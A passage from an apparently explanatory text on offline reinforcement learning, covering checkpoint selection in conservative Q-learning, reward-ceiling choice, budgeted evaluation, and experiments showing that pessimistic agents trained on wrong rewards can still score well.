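Kumar and colleagues' workflow avoids estimating returns. It compares training runs, and checkpoints (saved copies of an agent) within a run, much as developers in supervised learning compare training and validation losses. For conservative methods, the workflow defines the training error as the quantity the algorithm minimises and the test error as the negative of the policy's true return. In conservative Q-learning, the training error combines the Bellman error with the penalty on high values. A run with a poor return overfits if its training error is very low and underfits if its training error is high.

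Since the true return is unavailable, the developer of a conservative Q-learning policy looks for an indirect sign of overfitting, which is that the average Q-value of the logged state-action pairs rises and then falls. Conservative Q-learning keeps lowering the values of the actions that its policy selects. If it lowers them too far, the low values enter the Bellman targets and eventually reduce the values of logged actions too. By then the logged actions tend to have the highest values in their states, so the policy moves back towards the behaviour policy. The developer therefore keeps the checkpoint at the peak, or the next one if the policy network learns more slowly than the Q-network.

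This is almost the reverse of reward overfitting, where values are too high. An agent that still overrates unlogged actions has a large penalty term, so under these definitions it is underfitting. A developer who looks only for a peak could miss reward overfitting.

The developer can detect underfitting by training again with a larger network and checking whether the training errors fall. Errors that are large relative to the scale of the task also suggest underfitting. In one simulated task with 30 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, Bellman errors of 1 to 2 implied errors of 30 to 60 in the values, although the values of any two policies could differ by at most 30.

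Larger networks are also the main remedy for underfitting. The workflow's recommended remedy for overfitting is to restrict the Q-network, for example with a variational information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the state passes through the network. The developer changes the penalty weight α only if these remedies don't work, lowering it if the values keep falling and raising it if the penalty term stays large.

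Kumar and colleagues tested the workflow on two real robot arms. For one, a Sawyer, they had 100 logged trajectories for each of two tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer. Conservative Q-learning with default settings failed all 12 trials of each task. The Q-values had not fallen and the Bellman error was large, which suggested underfitting. With nine convolutional layers in the policy network instead of three, conservative Q-learning succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

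A WidowX arm learned to pick up an object and place it from 200 trajectories, 35% of them successful. This time the Q-values rose and fell, and the rule selected the checkpoint at epoch 50:

| Successes in 9 trials | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| With an information bottleneck | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

With the bottleneck, the Q-values levelled off instead of falling, and the later checkpoints all did well.

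The large improvement on the Sawyer arm came from correcting underfitting, so it doesn't test the rule about peaks. The real-world evidence for that rule is weaker, since a gap as wide as 7 successes against 2 would turn up about 6% of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally good. Simulations add some support. With only 50 or 100 trajectories, the values peaked and then fell, and the checkpoints at the peak were close to the best in the run.

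The workflow applies to conservative Q-learning and, with some changes, to BRAC. Kumar and colleagues call its guidelines heuristic. Without a penalty that pushes values down, the values can keep rising, so there may be no peak to find.

Other kinds of pessimism would need other signs. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that train many critics and use the lowest of their estimates. On average, the lowest of two estimates is about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 500 is about 3 below, so adding critics strengthens the penalty. An earlier method had needed up to 500 critics on some logs. The critics' disagreement about random actions also keeps growing for a long time during training, which strengthens the penalty even when the number of critics is fixed. A developer therefore has to choose the number of critics and the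 stopping time together.

### Setting a ceiling from quartiles

Wu and colleagues argued that the ceiling on their traffic controllers' local rewards is easier to set than the weight α because it has a clear meaning, as it determines what share of the logged local rewards to clip. They therefore suggested setting it at the second or third quartile.

A developer can estimate a reward quartile from a log. With 100 independent cycles, the log's median lies between the true 40th and 60th percentiles about 95% of the time. But knowing what share of rewards a ceiling clips is not enough to determine which ceiling leads to the best policy.

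Suppose the logged local rewards are spread evenly between −30 and −10, so the median is −20 and the third quartile is −15. One action always earns −21, and another earns −15 or −25 with equal probability. With a ceiling of −15, the second action is better because it averages −20. Lowering the ceiling to −20 reduces that average to −22.5, which makes the first action better. Both ceilings follow the recommendation, and the quartiles are no basis for choosing between them.

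The clipped share also changes when the policy changes. If a new controller raises every local reward by 5, the rewards run from −25 to −5, and a ceiling at the old median clips 75% of them instead of 50%.

A single quartile for the whole log also mixes different states. If the median is −20, every cycle with a short queue earns more than that, and every cycle with a long queue earns less, a ceiling at the median makes all short-queue local rewards equal but leaves long-queue ones unchanged. Training then includes the full reward from one lucky result for a rarely tried action in a long queue.

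The quartiles are still reasonable starting values. A developer can train agents with several ceilings and compare their actions in the logged states. If the agents mostly agree, the exact ceiling hardly matters; otherwise, the developer again needs off-policy evaluation to choose between them.

### Scores that depend on testing

Researchers mostly avoid these difficulties by testing their agents in a simulator. Reporting the best checkpoint can greatly raise published scores, as it apparently did for Diffusion-QL in the robot mazes. Tuning hyperparameters in the simulator also raises scores.

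Jackson and colleagues propose reporting the score as a function of the number of test episodes. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so its developers can't change the ranges from task to task. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from these ranges, then simulate a developer who has eight of them and can run one episode at a time. A standard bandit algorithm chooses which policy to run next, favouring those with high average returns or few trials. After each episode, they record the true average return of the policy that looks best so far. They repeat the simulation 500 times.

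None of the ten existing algorithms was consistently the best across the nine logs. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of test episodes on five logs, and implicit Q-learning did on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO, MOReL and a third model-based method never ranked above sixth and failed to beat behaviour cloning. Their developers originally evaluated them only on locomotion, so the hyperparameter ranges may not suit other tasks.

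Testing more policies sometimes led to a worse choice. On a Hopper log, some ReBRAC policies had lower average returns than others but higher returns in their best episodes. Suppose one policy always returns 80, while seven others return 100 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 58. If the developer runs the good policy and one bad policy for one episode each, the bad one looks better 30% of the time. If the developer runs all eight for one episode each, at least one bad policy looks better than the good one 92% of the time. The developer has to run each policy repeatedly to estimate its average return reliably.

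Later papers have begun to report results this way. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method's success rate in one robot maze was 80% after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers 114 datasets and finds that proper tuning often changes the ranking of algorithms and that different sets of benchmarks can support conflicting conclusions.

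In these budgeted comparisons, the score after one test episode is closest to what a developer with only a log would get. With only one episode, there are no other results to compare, so the choice of setting is effectively random.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Even a fairly measured score doesn't show that an agent has learned from its rewards without overfitting them, since it may hardly have used them. In 2023, Li, Misra and colleagues, in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every logged reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with its own negative. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five main algorithms on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. These are some of the scores for ATAC, an algorithm with provable pessimism:

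| Log | Behaviour cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first log, all three kinds of wrong reward gave better results than the true reward. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning.

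Li and colleagues explain this by pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic agent avoids leaving the logged data over the long term, not just at the next step, and they call this its survival instinct. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls. Before training on wrong rewards, they deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, so a fall took the agent outside the data.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step upright, γ is 0.99, and the agent expects a penalty of *p* for every step outside the data. With zero rewards, staying upright is worth 0 and falling at once is worth −100*p*, so the agent stays upright. With negated rewards, staying upright is worth −100, which is still better than falling if *p* exceeds 1. On the medium Hopper log, ATAC agents trained on zero rewards stayed upright for an average of 999.7 steps out of 1,000, while the logged episodes averaged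 457.

The bias in the data determines whether this caution helps. In the same log, an episode's score was almost proportional to its length, so a policy that kept the robot upright was usually a good one. An expert's log is biased differently but also helps, because nearly everything in it is worth imitating. By the main theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will be nearly optimal if every policy that stays within the data and does well under the given reward is also nearly optimal under the true one. The agent can therefore succeed either because the reward is correct or because the log is favourable.

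The failures fit this account. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. The medium-expert log contains behaviour of very different quality, and ATAC needed the true rewards to find the good part. The medium-replay log for Hopper comes from many policies and also contains several ways to survive. Broader coverage is usually an advantage, but it can make an agent more dependent on correct rewards.

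The team tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each log and each kind of reward, using true scores in the simulator to choose among at most four combinations of settings. This gave the agents some information about the true reward. The results show that a suitable strength existed, but a developer without the simulator might not have found it. Even with the simulator, tuning scores could be unreliable. For one algorithm trained on random rewards from a Hopper log, the chosen setting averaged 101 in two tuning runs but 59 in ten new ones.

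The deleted transitions also explain some failures that appear to come from wrong rewards. On the medium Walker2d log, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with true rewards when the team deleted the falls, so the wrong rewards were probably not the cause of the low score.

### Checking whether the reward matters

A regulariser strong enough to make an agent ignore its rewards will also stop the agent from overfitting them. Training will be stable and the score will be high on a favourable log, but the agent will fail at any task that requires behaviour the log does not already favour. Li and colleagues warn that such an agent may also reproduce social biases in the data, and that relabelling the rewards will not easily correct them.

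Comparison with behaviour cloning does not rule this out. On the medium Hopper log, ATAC beat cloning by about 40 points with no reward information except what came through tuning. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards too. From the results they estimate how favourable a log is:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\text{best possible return}}{\text{best possible return} - \text{lowest return with wrong rewards}}$$

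If the best possible score is 100, the ATAC results give about 12 for the medium Hopper log and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah log. A good score on the HalfCheetah log is much stronger evidence that the agent used its rewards.

Work on learned rewards has adopted similar controls, since a benchmark can't compare reward models if the agent does well with any reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries all three wrong rewards on each dataset and treats it as unsuitable if they lead to high performance. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores with the true reward and with zero reward as reference points for its reward models. It also notes that the reward has little effect on offline algorithms when the data come only from experts.

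Robustness to bad labels can be a warning sign too. The system in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) uses patients' labels to learn how they would like an algorithm to manage their glucose. Its performance deteriorated significantly only when the researchers reversed all the labels. They regard this as good for safety and suggest that pessimism may explain it. But if the reversed labels were spread evenly, the average reward would have been zero with half the labels reversed, and would have had the wrong sign beyond that. Something other than the labels was evidently maintaining performance, probably the logged treatment. This protects patients from their own labelling mistakes, but may also make it harder for them to change the treatment when their labels are right.

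A developer with only a log can run part of the test by training one agent on the logged rewards and another on rewards of zero, with the same regularisation, and comparing their actions in the logged states. If the agents nearly always agree, the rewards have had little influence. Otherwise, the first agent may be following real information or noise. Retraining it separately on each half of the log helps to show which, because choices based on noise should often differ between the halves. This check would miss errors that both halves share, such as a network's overestimate for an action absent from the log.

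A useful control experiment for the traffic controllers would be to shuffle the local rewards among the logged cycles before clipping them. This would keep the quartiles, and therefore the ceiling, but remove any connection between a junction's actions and its local reward. If waiting times in the simulator still stayed low late in training, something other than the information in the local rewards must have prevented the decline.
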